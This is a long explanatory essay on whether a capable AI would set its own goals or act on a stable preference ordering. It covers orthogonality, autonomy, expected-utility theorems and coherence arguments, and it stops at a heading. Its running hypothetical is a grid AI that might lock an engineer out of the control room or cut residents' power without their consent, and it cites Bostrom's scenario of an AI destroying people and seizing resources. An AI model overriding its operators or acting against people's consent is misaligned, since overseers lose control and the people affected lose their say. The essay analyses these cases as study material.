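# Would an AI that understands its own agency decide how to treat humans, or follow a stable preference ordering?

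## What it would mean for an AI to decide how to treat humans

Artificial intelligence systems increasingly place financial trades, drive taxis, and write and run software without a person approving each step. How such a system treats people depends partly on its aims. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about where a very capable system's aims would come from and whether it could change them. Some hold that an AI that understood what makes it an agent could decide for itself how to treat humans. Others expect it to act on a stable ranking of outcomes and its beliefs about the world. The dispute draws on decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and on a much older argument in moral philosophy about whether reason can determine what goals to pursue or only how to achieve them.

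An imaginary AI runs a regional power grid. A winter storm brings down two lines, and the AI has one minute to cut some customers off. The engineer on duty orders it to keep an industrial district connected, but the AI estimates a one-in-five chance that obeying will burn out a transformer that also feeds a hospital. It can phone the engineer and explain the risk, which will use up most of the minute. It can also help her by carrying out the order, ignore the order and cut the district off, or override her by locking the control room out until the storm has passed. The AI can accurately describe which part of its software makes the forecasts, how its training rewarded uninterrupted supply, and how heavily it weighs an engineer's instruction against a forecast of damage.

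This kind of time pressure is already common. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a driverless car must sometimes avoid an accident faster than it could consult anyone. If the grid AI locks the engineer out, did it decide to do so, or did its training determine the action? And would a better understanding of its own workings have made any difference? Both questions are ambiguous, which causes much of the disagreement.

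### Agents, planners and goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to bring about. This definition is deliberately minimal. AI researchers often call a system an agent without supposing that it has experiences or bears moral responsibility. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that this usage fits poorly with what philosophers mean by the word.

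Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher, treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions. An agent represents its surroundings and itself, has goals, assigns expected values to its possible actions, selects among them, plans and monitors itself over time, learns from differences between expected and actual results, and does all this more or less without outside control. They attribute some agency even to a sponge larva, which swims toward light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to settle, though it cannot plan. A planner is an agent that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results before acting. The grid AI is a planner because it simulates how each of its options would unfold during the storm and compares the outcomes.

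An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The grid AI wants the transformer intact because an intact transformer keeps the power on. Consulting engineers could be a final goal, if the AI cares about their having a say, or an instrumental one, if it has found that they usually know something useful. On most nights nobody could tell which it was, but the difference would show if the AI expected to lose the transformer by consulting them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives an extreme example, an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as that served the calculation, but it would destroy them once it expected that to yield more decimals.

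Most choices put several things at stake at once, so what matters is how the agent ranks the combinations: a dark factory and an obeyed engineer against a lit hospital and a locked control room. A ranking of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, from better to worse by the agent's own lights is its preference ordering. (Decision theorists represent such an ordering by numbers, called utilities, and weight them by probability when the results are uncertain.)

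People set most of the end goals of current AI systems and leave the systems to work out sub-goals and plans. Chai and Railton add that the concept of agency does not require this arrangement, since humans and other animals form and modify end goals as well as plans.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The name refers to his picture of intelligence and goals as two perpendicular axes, with a possible agent at nearly every point. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a superb planner might care only about the number of grains of sand on a particular beach. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself,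 might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom says explicitly that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a powerful AI a goal of one's choosing. The thesis is also compatible with the view that intelligence brings moral knowledge. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, allows that a superintelligent AI might answer moral questions better than anyone alive and write excellent ethics papers, and still not care about what it morally ought to do. The thesis also leaves open whether an agent's final goals can change. The claim that a capable agent would normally keep its final goals, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve them, rests on a separate argument.

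### Two senses of "decide"

In the weaker sense, an AI decides when its action results from its own deliberation. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives an account of free will that can serve as a test for this. The system must be an intentional agent, one that acts toward goals on the basis of states that work as beliefs and desires. It must have more than one course of action open to it. And those states must make the difference to what it does, so that it would have acted otherwise without them and would have acted the same way with them in similar circumstances. Suppose the grid AI locks the engineer out because it ranks the hospital's supply above her authority. If it would have left her in charge under the opposite ranking, and would lock her out again on a similar night, the lockout was its decision.

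An AI with a fixed preference ordering can still decide in this sense. List dislikes alcohol and always orders something else at restaurants. Friends who know this can predict his order, but he still chooses it. The same holds for an AI whose ranking came from training, because List does not require agents to control what shaped their preferences, and no human has that control either. One could even argue that this kind of choice requires some ranking, at least of the options at hand, because without one the AI would have forecasts of four outcomes and no way to use them.

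A chess program also scores its options and takes the best, but a simple rule that maps each board position to the next explains its play equally well, so List does not describe it as making choices. He reserves that description for systems whose behaviour we explain better by treating them as choosers, which presumably includes an AI that weighs an engineer's order against a hospital.

In the stronger sense, an AI that decides how to treat humans also chooses the standards it decides by. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig observes that engineers call a machine autonomous when it picks its actions without human guidance, but take for granted that its goal is fixed. Philosophers since Kant have used the word for the capacity to "give oneself the law", which means deciding one's own goal or principle of action. Totschnig gives the example of an agent that decides by itself to pursue knowledge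 or justice. He argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself might change its final goal, and asks how confident anyone could be that the law it chose would include respect for human beings.

It is hard to tell when an AI has chosen its own standards. The grid AI might review the night of the storm, conclude that it had cared too much about uninterrupted supply, and from then on put people's control over their own infrastructure first. Whether it has chosen its standards depends on what it based that conclusion on. If training had also given it a deeper goal, the long-run welfare of the region, and the review showed that maintaining supply regardless of the consequences served the region badly, then it has found a better means to an end it already had.

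Dennis (2020), a computer scientist replying to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, describes a hierarchy of this sort. An AI has the lower-level goal of maximising paper clips and the higher-level goal of serving humanity. When the world has enough paper clips, the AI switches to a different product to serve the higher-level goal. Dennis expects Totschnig would still deny that this system is fully autonomous, because its goal of serving humanity never changes. She is less sure that the denial matters, since many lay people would readily call the system autonomous because it behaves flexibly.

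The dispute is over whether an AI could revise the root, the standard by which it judges everything else, and what would guide it in doing so. Nobody disputes that it could revise the lower levels. *free agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety discussion, describes a design in which the designer supplies a starting evaluation and the agent updates it by reasoning, periodically or when certain conditions are met. One commenter objected that the starting evaluation is central, and doubted that agents with different starting evaluations would converge through reasoning. If the commenter is right, the designer's first choice would still shape the AI's eventual standards, even if the AI rewrote them many times. That influence would matter more to the people living under the grid than whether the AI counts as autonomous.

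### Three readings of "understands what makes it an agent"

The grid AI's account of its own software shows one kind of self-understanding, knowledge of the mechanism that produces its choices. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) reviews experiments that found evidence of this in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers trained some models to make high-risk decisions, and the models could afterwards describe that tendency, although the training data never mentioned it. Other models predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, apparently using internal information rather than text about themselves.

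Ward distinguishes these abilities from self-reflection, the capacity to look objectively at one's own values and how one acquired them, and to change as a result. At the start of 2025, he knew of no work that had tested any AI system for it. Knowing where a desire came from doesn't necessarily change it. An engineer can know exactly why she craves cigarettes and still crave them, and an AI could likewise trace its concern for uninterrupted supply to its training and be no less concerned.

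On another reading, the AI understands what its existence and actions depend on. The grid AI runs on servers that need electricity, that technicians repair, and that the engineer's employer can switch off. The AI must know that such facts apply to itself, not just know them in general. Ward gives the example of an AI that knows that certain systems should send their users regular updates but doesn't know that it is one of them, and so sends none.

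This kind of understanding bears on how an AI treats people, since people control much of what it needs, but it is not obvious whether it would lead the AI to treat them better or worse. Chai and Railton argue that agents, both human and artificial, share a concern with having the freedom, security and resources to pursue their goals, and that this gives them a common interest in mutual restraint. Bostrom starts from similar needs but concludes that an agent may have reason to acquire resources without limit and to eliminate whatever threatens it. The conclusions differ partly because Chai and Railton picture a society of agents in which any agent might be dominated by another, while Bostrom's worst cases involve an agent with no serious rival.

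On the most demanding reading, an AI understands its own agency only if it grasps the norms that come with being an agent at all. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, describes reflective self-consciousness as a unified standpoint from which a subject takes positions on how things are, evaluates them under norms of truth and value, and revises them in light of reasons. Constitutivists, who are moral philosophers, make the stronger claim that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what it is to be one. If they are right, an AI that knew all about its code and power supply but missed those norms would have missed something about itself. Experiments can show whether a model predicts its own behaviour but not whether such norms exist, so a good score on an introspection test is not evidence for or against the constitutivist claim.

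### Four positions

Four answers to the question run through the literature, and each describes the grid AI differently.

- A capable planner acts on a stable preference ordering, so whether the AI phones the engineer or locks her out follows from that ordering and its beliefs about the storm.
- An AI that understands itself is free to revise its ends, and might come to give the engineer's authority a weight that nobody trained into it, or take away a weight that somebody did.
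- Agency itself brings duties to other agents, and an AI that fully grasped what it is would recognise that it owes the engineer something.
- A capable AI need not have a single ordering at all, and may have no settled preference between a safer hospital and an obeyed engineer.

Bostrom's work is a standard source for the first answer, which Totschnig calls the predominant view in writing on the long-term risks of AI. Totschnig defends the second answer, as do Müller and Cannon (2021), in part, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They accept that intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense can serve any goal, but argue that a generally intelligent system could also reflect on its goals and perhaps revise them. Constitutivists give the third answer, and Chai and Railton come close to it by arguing from what agents need from one another.

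Some of these answers are compatible. Dennis doubts that a real AI would always act to maximise a utility function, a view close to the fourth answer. She also thinks it highly likely that people will build AIs that can and will change their utility functions, as in the second answer, but she maintains that an AI whose utility function never changed might still count as fully autonomous.

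## How preferences and probabilities together select a policy

If an AI's treatment of people follows from its beliefs and its ranking of outcomes, it should be possible to work out its conduct from them. Decision theorists do this with fairly simple arithmetic, but the ranking has to cover more than outcomes, because two AIs can rank outcomes in the same order, hold the same beliefs and still treat people differently.

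Suppose the grid AI wants to replace a worn switch on a calm night, which will leave a village without power for an hour. It can ask the residents first, which will delay the work by a week but is certain to identify an hour they accept. Or it can go ahead tonight without asking. If the residents would have agreed, it finishes on time and has their consent in a loose sense. If they would have refused, it has acted against their wishes.

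An agent's utility function assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome. Suppose the job done on time with consent has utility 1, the job done against the residents' wishes has utility 0, and the job done late with consent has some utility d in between. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Asking gives d for certain. If p is the probability that the residents would have agreed, going ahead without asking has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. An AI that maximises expected utility therefore asks when d is larger than p and goes ahead when d is smaller.

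With d = 0.8, the AI asks the residents when it thinks they are 70% likely to agree, but goes ahead without asking when it thinks they are 90% likely to agree. With d = 0.4, it goes ahead without asking even at 70%. In all three cases, the AI ranks finishing on time with consent highest and overriding the residents lowest, so that ranking alone doesn't determine whether it will ask them.

The missing information is how the AI ranks gambles, which d measures. An AI with d = 0.8 is indifferent between finishing late with consent and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of finishing on time with consent and a 20% chance of overriding the residents, so it will accept up to a 20% risk of overriding them to save a week. The AI with d = 0.4 will accept up to a 60% risk.

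The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a similar example about a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. She would most like to be dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet. If her utilities for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. If they are 8, 4 and 2, in the same order, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

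### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far we have assumed that the AI in the example weighs gambles by expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences over lotteries fit this description. Lotteries are gambles whose probabilities the agent knows.

Write A ≽ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B if it prefers A, and A ∼ B if it is indifferent. The letters can stand for outcomes or for gambles, and αA + (1 − α)C is the gamble that gives A with probability α and otherwise C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms, which in slightly adapted form are:

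- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, so A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some probability α for which αA + (1 − α)C ∼ B.
- Independence: for any C and any α above 0, A ≽ B if and only if αA + (1 − α)C ≽ αB + (1 − α)C.

Completeness means that for any two outcomes, such as a late job and a risky one, the AI must prefer one or be indifferent. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires this. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences, which could expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off.

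Continuity guarantees that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose a grid AI would rather finish on time than late but won't accept any risk, however small, of overriding the residents to do so. It can compare every pair of options, and its preferences have no cycles. But no gamble between its best and worst outcomes is exactly as good to it as finishing late with consent, so its preferences can't be represented as maximizing the expected value of a single numerical utility function. People who want an AI to treat some acts as absolutely forbidden may be asking for preferences like these.

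Such a prohibition is awkward to apply, because almost everything a grid operator does has a tiny chance of going against somebody's wishes. The encyclopedia has a similar example of people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 but would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, though a car might kill them.

Independence means a component common to two gambles shouldn't affect the choice between them. Suppose the AI would rather ask the residents than go ahead with a 90% chance that they would agree. Now add a 50% chance that, whatever the AI does, the grid's owner will cut the village off tonight against the residents' wishes. Asking then gives a 50% chance of finishing late with consent, and going ahead gives a 45% chance of finishing on time with consent. An AI that switched to going ahead would violate independence, because its first choice requires d to be above 0.9 and its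 second requires d to be below 0.9.

People often choose in a similar way. In a version of a problem the economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so no single utility function for money fits both choices. A common defence of these choices is that ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain $2,400.

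Fishburn and Wakker (1995) report that von Neumann and Morgenstern never explicitly stated the independence axiom, which caused great confusion until Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a proof in Lean 4, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows. This proof uses a slightly different continuity axiom and covers both the existence of the utility function and the extent to which it is unique.

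The proof works by substituting gambles for outcomes. It assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, every other outcome is as good to the agent as some gamble between those two, and the outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, the agent can swap an outcome for its matching gamble inside any larger gamble without making the larger gamble better or worse.

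Take a gamble with a 30% chance of the job on time with consent, a 50% chance of the job late with consent and a 20% chance of overriding the residents. If d = 0.8, the AI can replace the late job with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. The whole gamble then amounts to a 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst. That 0.7 is also its expected utility. After these substitutions, gambles differ only in their chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the one with the higher chance. (This assumes that only the final probabilities matter to the agent, and not the number of stages in a gamble. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists that assumption as a fifth axiom.)

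The AI's preferences determine its utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit. If u represents those preferences, the only other functions that do are those of the form u′ = au + b, where a is positive. For example, multiplying the AI's utilities by 20 and subtracting 10 turns 1, 0.8 and 0 into 10, 6 and −10. At p = 0.7, going ahead is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 and asking is worth 6, so the AI still asks. At p = 0.9, going ahead is worth 8, so it still goes ahead. Similarly, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers but not which of two days was warmer, or how the gap between two days compares with the gap between two others.

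Squaring the utilities, by contrast, would keep the outcomes in the same order but change 0.8 to 0.64, so at p = 0.7 the AI would then go ahead.

A utility of 0 for overriding the residents therefore doesn't mean that the AI is neutral about it, since the zero point is arbitrary. And if a resident's utility for the late job were 0.8 on a similar scale, that wouldn't show that the resident and the AI cared equally about it, because each scale has its own unit.

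### Deriving the probabilities as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but the grid AI's 0.7 is its own estimate of how the residents would respond. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that, under stronger conditions, an agent's preferences determine its probabilities as well as its utilities. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed a method for deriving both from preferences in 1926.

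Savage distinguished states of the world, which the agent cannot control, from the outcomes it cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, if the agent goes ahead tonight, the job is done on time with consent in every state where the residents would agree, and against their wishes in every other state.

We can then infer the agent's comparative beliefs from its bets. Suppose the grid AI can win a new transformer for a different district by betting either that the villagers would agree to tonight's outage or that a ball drawn from an urn of seven red and three white balls will be red. If it is indifferent between these bets, it thinks the villagers' agreement is as likely as a red ball, so its p is 0.7. If it prefers to bet on the villagers' agreement, its p is higher.

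For this to work in general, Savage needed six axioms:

- The agent's preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
- States in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and it does the work of independence.
- How the agent ranks two outcomes doesn't depend on the state in which they occur.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
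- The agent prefers at least one act to another.
- The states can be divided so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one piece, even to something terrible, never reverses a strict preference.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all six has exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique up to its zero point and unit. It prefers whichever act f has the higher value of

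U(f) = u(f(s₁))P(s₁) + u(f(s₂))P(s₂) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states and f(s₁) is the outcome of f in state s₁. So the utilities and the probabilities both come from a single ranking of acts. In the village example, that ranking would fix both d and p.

Savage's agent must, however, have preferences over a very long list of acts, one for every possible assignment of outcomes to states. One such act would get the job done on time with the residents' consent in a state where they would refuse. No AI could carry that out, and it is hard to see what preferring it would mean. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty about drinking lemonade "in hot weather" on a cold day. The sure-thing principle also seems reasonable only if the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely the states are. That condition could fail in the village, where a polite request might make the residents more willing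 to agree.

Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, avoids both problems. It uses the probability of each result given the act, and the agent needs preferences only over things it considers possible. But the same preferences can then fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two events is more likely. To infer the grid AI's p from its choices, someone would therefore have to ask it about Savage's impossible acts or have other evidence of its beliefs.

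### From a single choice to a policy

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a policy as a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. For each policy, the agent's model of the world assigns a probability to each course of events that might follow. An expected-utility maximiser picks the policy with the highest average utility, weighting each course of events by its probability.

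Suppose p = 0.7 and the grid AI can run a quick check before it decides, perhaps by searching past complaints and planned village events. The check returns "clear" with probability 0.9 if the residents would agree and 0.3 if they would not.

In 1,000 villages like this one, 700 would agree, and 630 of those would get a "clear". The other 300 would refuse, but 90 of them would also get a "clear". After a "clear", the AI should therefore put the probability of agreement at 630 out of 720, or 0.875. Without one, it should put the probability at 70 out of 280, or 0.25. This way of revising a probability in light of evidence is called Bayes' rule.

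Leaving random rules aside, there are four policies to compare:

| Policy | Expected utility if d = 0.8 | Expected utility if d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| Always go ahead | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Go ahead on "clear", otherwise ask | 0.854 | 0.742 |
| Ask on "clear", otherwise go ahead | 0.646 | 0.358 |

The figure of 0.854 comes from a 63% chance of finishing on time with consent, worth 1, and a 28% chance of asking and finishing late, worth 0.8. In the remaining 9% of cases the check wrongly reads "clear" and the AI overrides the residents.

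One of these AIs asked and the other went ahead when there was no check, but with the check both go ahead on "clear" and ask otherwise. This policy is best for any d between 0.25 and 0.875, so residents who knew p and watched either AI for years would learn only that its d was in that range. If they didn't know p, they would learn less, because an AI that asks might care a great deal about consent or might just expect the residents to refuse. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world.

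Running the check also raises the best available expected utility for both AIs, from 0.8 to 0.854 for one and from 0.7 to 0.742 for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good that an expected-utility maximiser will always seek free evidence that might bear on its decision, provided it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that an agent that violates independence will, in some possible situation, prefer not to have information.

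Good's result allows a maximiser to act without consulting people. Asking the residents takes a week, so it isn't free evidence, and a check is useful only if it could change what the AI does. Whatever the check showed, the AI would ask the residents if d = 0.9 and go ahead without asking if d = 0.2.

### Computing utilities, acting as if, and ought

People who call an AI an expected-utility maximiser may mean that it computes utilities, that it acts as if it did, or that it ought to act that way. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence.

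The claim that it computes them is about its internal workings. A program might store the numbers 1, 0.8 and 0, multiply them by probabilities and compare the results, but a single line of code, "go ahead on 'clear', otherwise ask", would produce the same behavior in the village. Comparing every policy also soon becomes impossible, so any real system must take shortcuts. With ten yes-or-no checks instead of one, there are 1,024 possible sets of readings, and the number of policies that either ask or go ahead after each set has 309 digits. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture.

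How a system selects its policy matters when circumstances change. Suppose the check deteriorates and now reads "clear" 60% of the time when the residents would refuse, and the AI knows this. A "clear" reading then means only a 78% chance that they would agree. An AI that recalculates with d = 0.8 will stop relying on the check and always ask. An AI that recalculates with d = 0.4 will keep its old policy, and so will the single line of code. All three behaved identically before the check deteriorated.

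The theorems concern the claim that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that this claim is weaker than it looks, and compare it to describing a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller. In another of their examples, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences among actions unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, but still prefers to keep her safe. The theorems would still assign him his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe his state of mind.

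Whether an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility depends on how one describes the outcomes. The village example did not distinguish between an outage the residents had consented to and one they would have accepted if asked. An AI that cared about actually asking them would distinguish the two, and its choices might look inconsistent to an observer who didn't. But an observer who can invent a new distinction whenever the AI seems inconsistent can fit a utility function to almost anything it does.

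The claim that an agent ought to maximise expected utility also requires the premise that rational preferences satisfy the axioms. Critics dispute this premise for several reasons besides the Allais problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists the main challenges as infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

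Even if the premise is true, this "ought" requires only consistency. An AI with d = 0.01 would go ahead whenever it put the chance of the residents agreeing above 1%. The residents would have good reason to object, but the AI's preferences could still satisfy all the axioms.

The theorems show what follows if an AI's preferences satisfy the axioms, but they don't establish that an AI will have such preferences. Economists have long applied the theory to people, whose preferences often violate the axioms. Whether a capable AI would come closer to satisfying the axioms depends on how developers train it and on what happens to systems whose preferences violate them.

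## The case that a capable planner acts on a stable preference ordering

People who expect a capable AI to act on a stable ranking of outcomes usually start by pointing out that an AI whose preferences violate the axioms can lose things it wants and get nothing in return. They add that an AI can't plan without some way of ranking outcomes, and that the AI itself, its developers and its competitors all have reasons to remove inconsistencies. These claims are separate, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

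### Losses by the agent's own lights

The classical theorems begin with axioms. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) admitted it is hard to argue that an AI that developed in some complicated way will obey a particular list of axioms. He thought it more convincing to show that an agent loses something by violating them. Almost any goal requires space, time, matter and usable energy, so he looked for "vulnerabilities", where an agent uses up these resources with no benefit from its own perspective.

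The simplest vulnerability is a cyclic preference. Suppose the grid AI can buy backup power from suppliers A, B and C. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay 1 unit to switch to a supplier it prefers. It first signs a contract with A, and a broker then offers it three swaps in turn.

| Swap | Why the AI accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | It prefers C to A | 1 |
| C for B | It prefers B to C | 2 |
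| B for A | It prefers A to B | 3 |

The AI again has its contract with A, but 3 fewer units of money. If it had refused every offer, it would have the same contract and all its money. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives the same example with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He calls the buyer's behavior a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would have done strictly better.

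An agent can lose in this way without a broker. Omohundro describes a driver who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, in Berkeley to San Francisco, and in Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so wastes time and fuel driving in circles. He also recalls a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month.

Any of the six strict rankings of A, B and C would prevent the loss, so the need to remove the cycle doesn't determine which supplier the AI should favour. The AI might also avoid the loss while keeping the cycle. The pump works only if the AI judges each offer separately, and an AI that foresaw all three could refuse the first. But a preference that an agent has to plan around in this way does little to guide its actions.

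Avoiding cycles gives the AI a ranking. Yudkowsky argues that avoiding waste also requires consistent rates of exchange. His example uses apples and oranges, but it also applies to the grid. Suppose the AI schedules one repair crew and wants more hours of supply for both a village and a clinic. On Monday it gives up 8 village hours to gain 2 clinic hours. On Tuesday it gives up 1 clinic hour to gain 2 village hours, and on Wednesday it gives up another clinic hour to gain 3 village hours. After the three trades, the village has lost 3 hours with no gain for the clinic.

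On Monday the AI acted as if a clinic hour was worth at least 4 village hours, but on Tuesday it acted as if a clinic hour was worth at most 2. If it had used any fixed rate, it would have refused at least one of the trades. So an AI that never wastes supply like this acts as if it had a fixed rate.

Many people dislike setting an exchange rate between money and human lives. Yudkowsky cites an experiment from 2000 about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry at him for even considering the question. Yet an administrator who paid for the transplant and turned down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people could have saved more lives with less money. Using the same rate for both decisions would avoid this, but consistency doesn't determine what that rate should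 be.

Uncertainty can also lead an AI with inconsistent preferences to waste resources. The AI described earlier would rather ask the residents than go ahead with a 90% chance that they would agree, but it prefers going ahead if there is a 50% chance that the grid's owner will cut the village off regardless. Suppose it currently plans to ask, and changing the plan uses 1 unit of resources. Before the owner decides, the AI uses a unit to change the plan to going ahead. If the owner then cuts the village off, the change has achieved nothing. If the owner doesn't, the AI once again prefers to ask, and uses another unit to change the plan back. In both cases it would have done better by keeping its original plan. Yudkowsky gives this argument with the same probabilities and prizes of $1 million and $5 million.

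Inconsistent probabilities can also expose the AI to a certain loss. If it were 60% sure that the residents would agree and 70% sure that they would refuse, it would value a contract paying 0.8 units in either case at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 units. It would therefore give up 1 unit for the contract and lose 0.2 units whatever the residents decided.

Yudkowsky says such demonstrations aren't proofs, and for proofs he points to results such as the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. In his summary, any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some starting probabilities or does strictly worse than a rule that does. He is impressed that many theorems with different starting points lead to the same structure of probabilities and utilities, and he knows of no rival theory with comparable support. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that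 any theorem establishes the general claim, mainly because of disagreement about completeness.

He also concedes that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. But he argues that people might be unable to spot a very capable AI's remaining inconsistencies, so it would look consistent to them. That seems right, but while an engineer who can't find any flaw to exploit has good reason to treat the AI as if it had a preference ordering, she still doesn't know what the ordering is.

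### Why planning needs a ranking

The threat of loss might make an AI's preferences more consistent, but it doesn't explain why the AI would have preferences at all. Defenders of this position base that explanation on how planning works.

On a routine night, the grid AI could manage by habit, throwing the switch that worked the last time it saw the same fault. If a storm brings down an unusual pair of lines, no stored response fits. The AI then has to propose a sequence of actions, predict the result, judge it, and revise the proposal until the predicted result is good enough. Its predictor can forecast that a plan will leave the hospital dark, but something else must count that against the plan, or the search would have no basis for choosing one plan over another.

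Some programs have separate modules for predicting outcomes and evaluating them. MuZero, which Google DeepMind built to play board games and video games, learns to predict what matters about the positions its moves lead to and to estimate how good those positions are. Language models do something similar when they write out several approaches to a problem and discard the ones that fail, though they have no separately trained evaluator of this kind.

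The search gives no weight to anything the evaluator omits. If the grid AI's evaluator counts only hours of supply, the engineer's order matters only through its effect on those hours.

In an online debate in 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much follows from this. Yudkowsky predicted that any AI trained until it solves many novel problems will by default weight aspects of outcomes by how much it values them, and weight possible courses of events as well. He expected it to roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. This is close to maximising expected utility, although nobody would have programmed the AI to do so.

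Richard Ngo, who was more optimistic about controlling advanced AI, asked what successful predictions the theory had already made. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, think some events are more likely than others, and prefer actions that are likely to lead to what they want. He also cited the Apollo programme, in which brains that had evolved on the savanna got people to the moon. Ngo replied that these facts were known in advance, and that people easily overrate a theory that fits what they already know. He expected a deep theory to reveal something new. Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with that record, but he counted only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings. He thought that people who set his theory aside would end up relying on an unstated one.

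Ngo's doubt seems most damaging to the part about multiplying probabilities by utilities. An agent can want some things more than others and act on forecasts while choosing in many different ways, including the ways people choose in the Allais problem. People reached the moon with preferences that violate the independence axiom, so at least up to that level of ability, solving new problems requires predictions and some way of judging them, but not expected-utility maximisation.

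### From one task to everything

Planning for a task requires ranking the results that matter to that task, but it doesn't obviously require one ranking of everything. A chess program and a route planner can run on the same computer without anyone having to compare the value of a won game with that of a faster route. The grid AI could likewise judge its storm plans by hours of supply and its maintenance plans by cost.

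The two evaluators conflict when both need the same repair crew. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess-playing machine whose owners also want it to play checkers. Each time it acts, it has to choose between the games, and so has to decide how to weigh one against the other. If the grid AI's weights shift from one day to the next, it can lose village hours without gaining anything elsewhere, as it did between Monday and Wednesday. An AI with wider responsibilities and longer plans will meet more of these conflicts, and a single set of weights would resolve them all consistently.

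The AI doesn't have to resolve these conflicts itself, though. The electricity company could decide each morning whether storm repairs or maintenance come first. The AI would still be an excellent planner on both jobs, but its ordering would be partly the company's. An AI that plans for whatever goal a user types in ranks results during each request, but it may rank them in the opposite order for the next user. An AI could also settle only the conflicts that come up and leave the rest open, which defenders of incomplete preferences take seriously.

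The argument from planning is therefore strong for a single problem but weaker for an agent's conduct as a whole. It extends to the agent's overall conduct only if the AI has many uses for the same limited resources and decides for itself which comes first.

### A proof about the predictor

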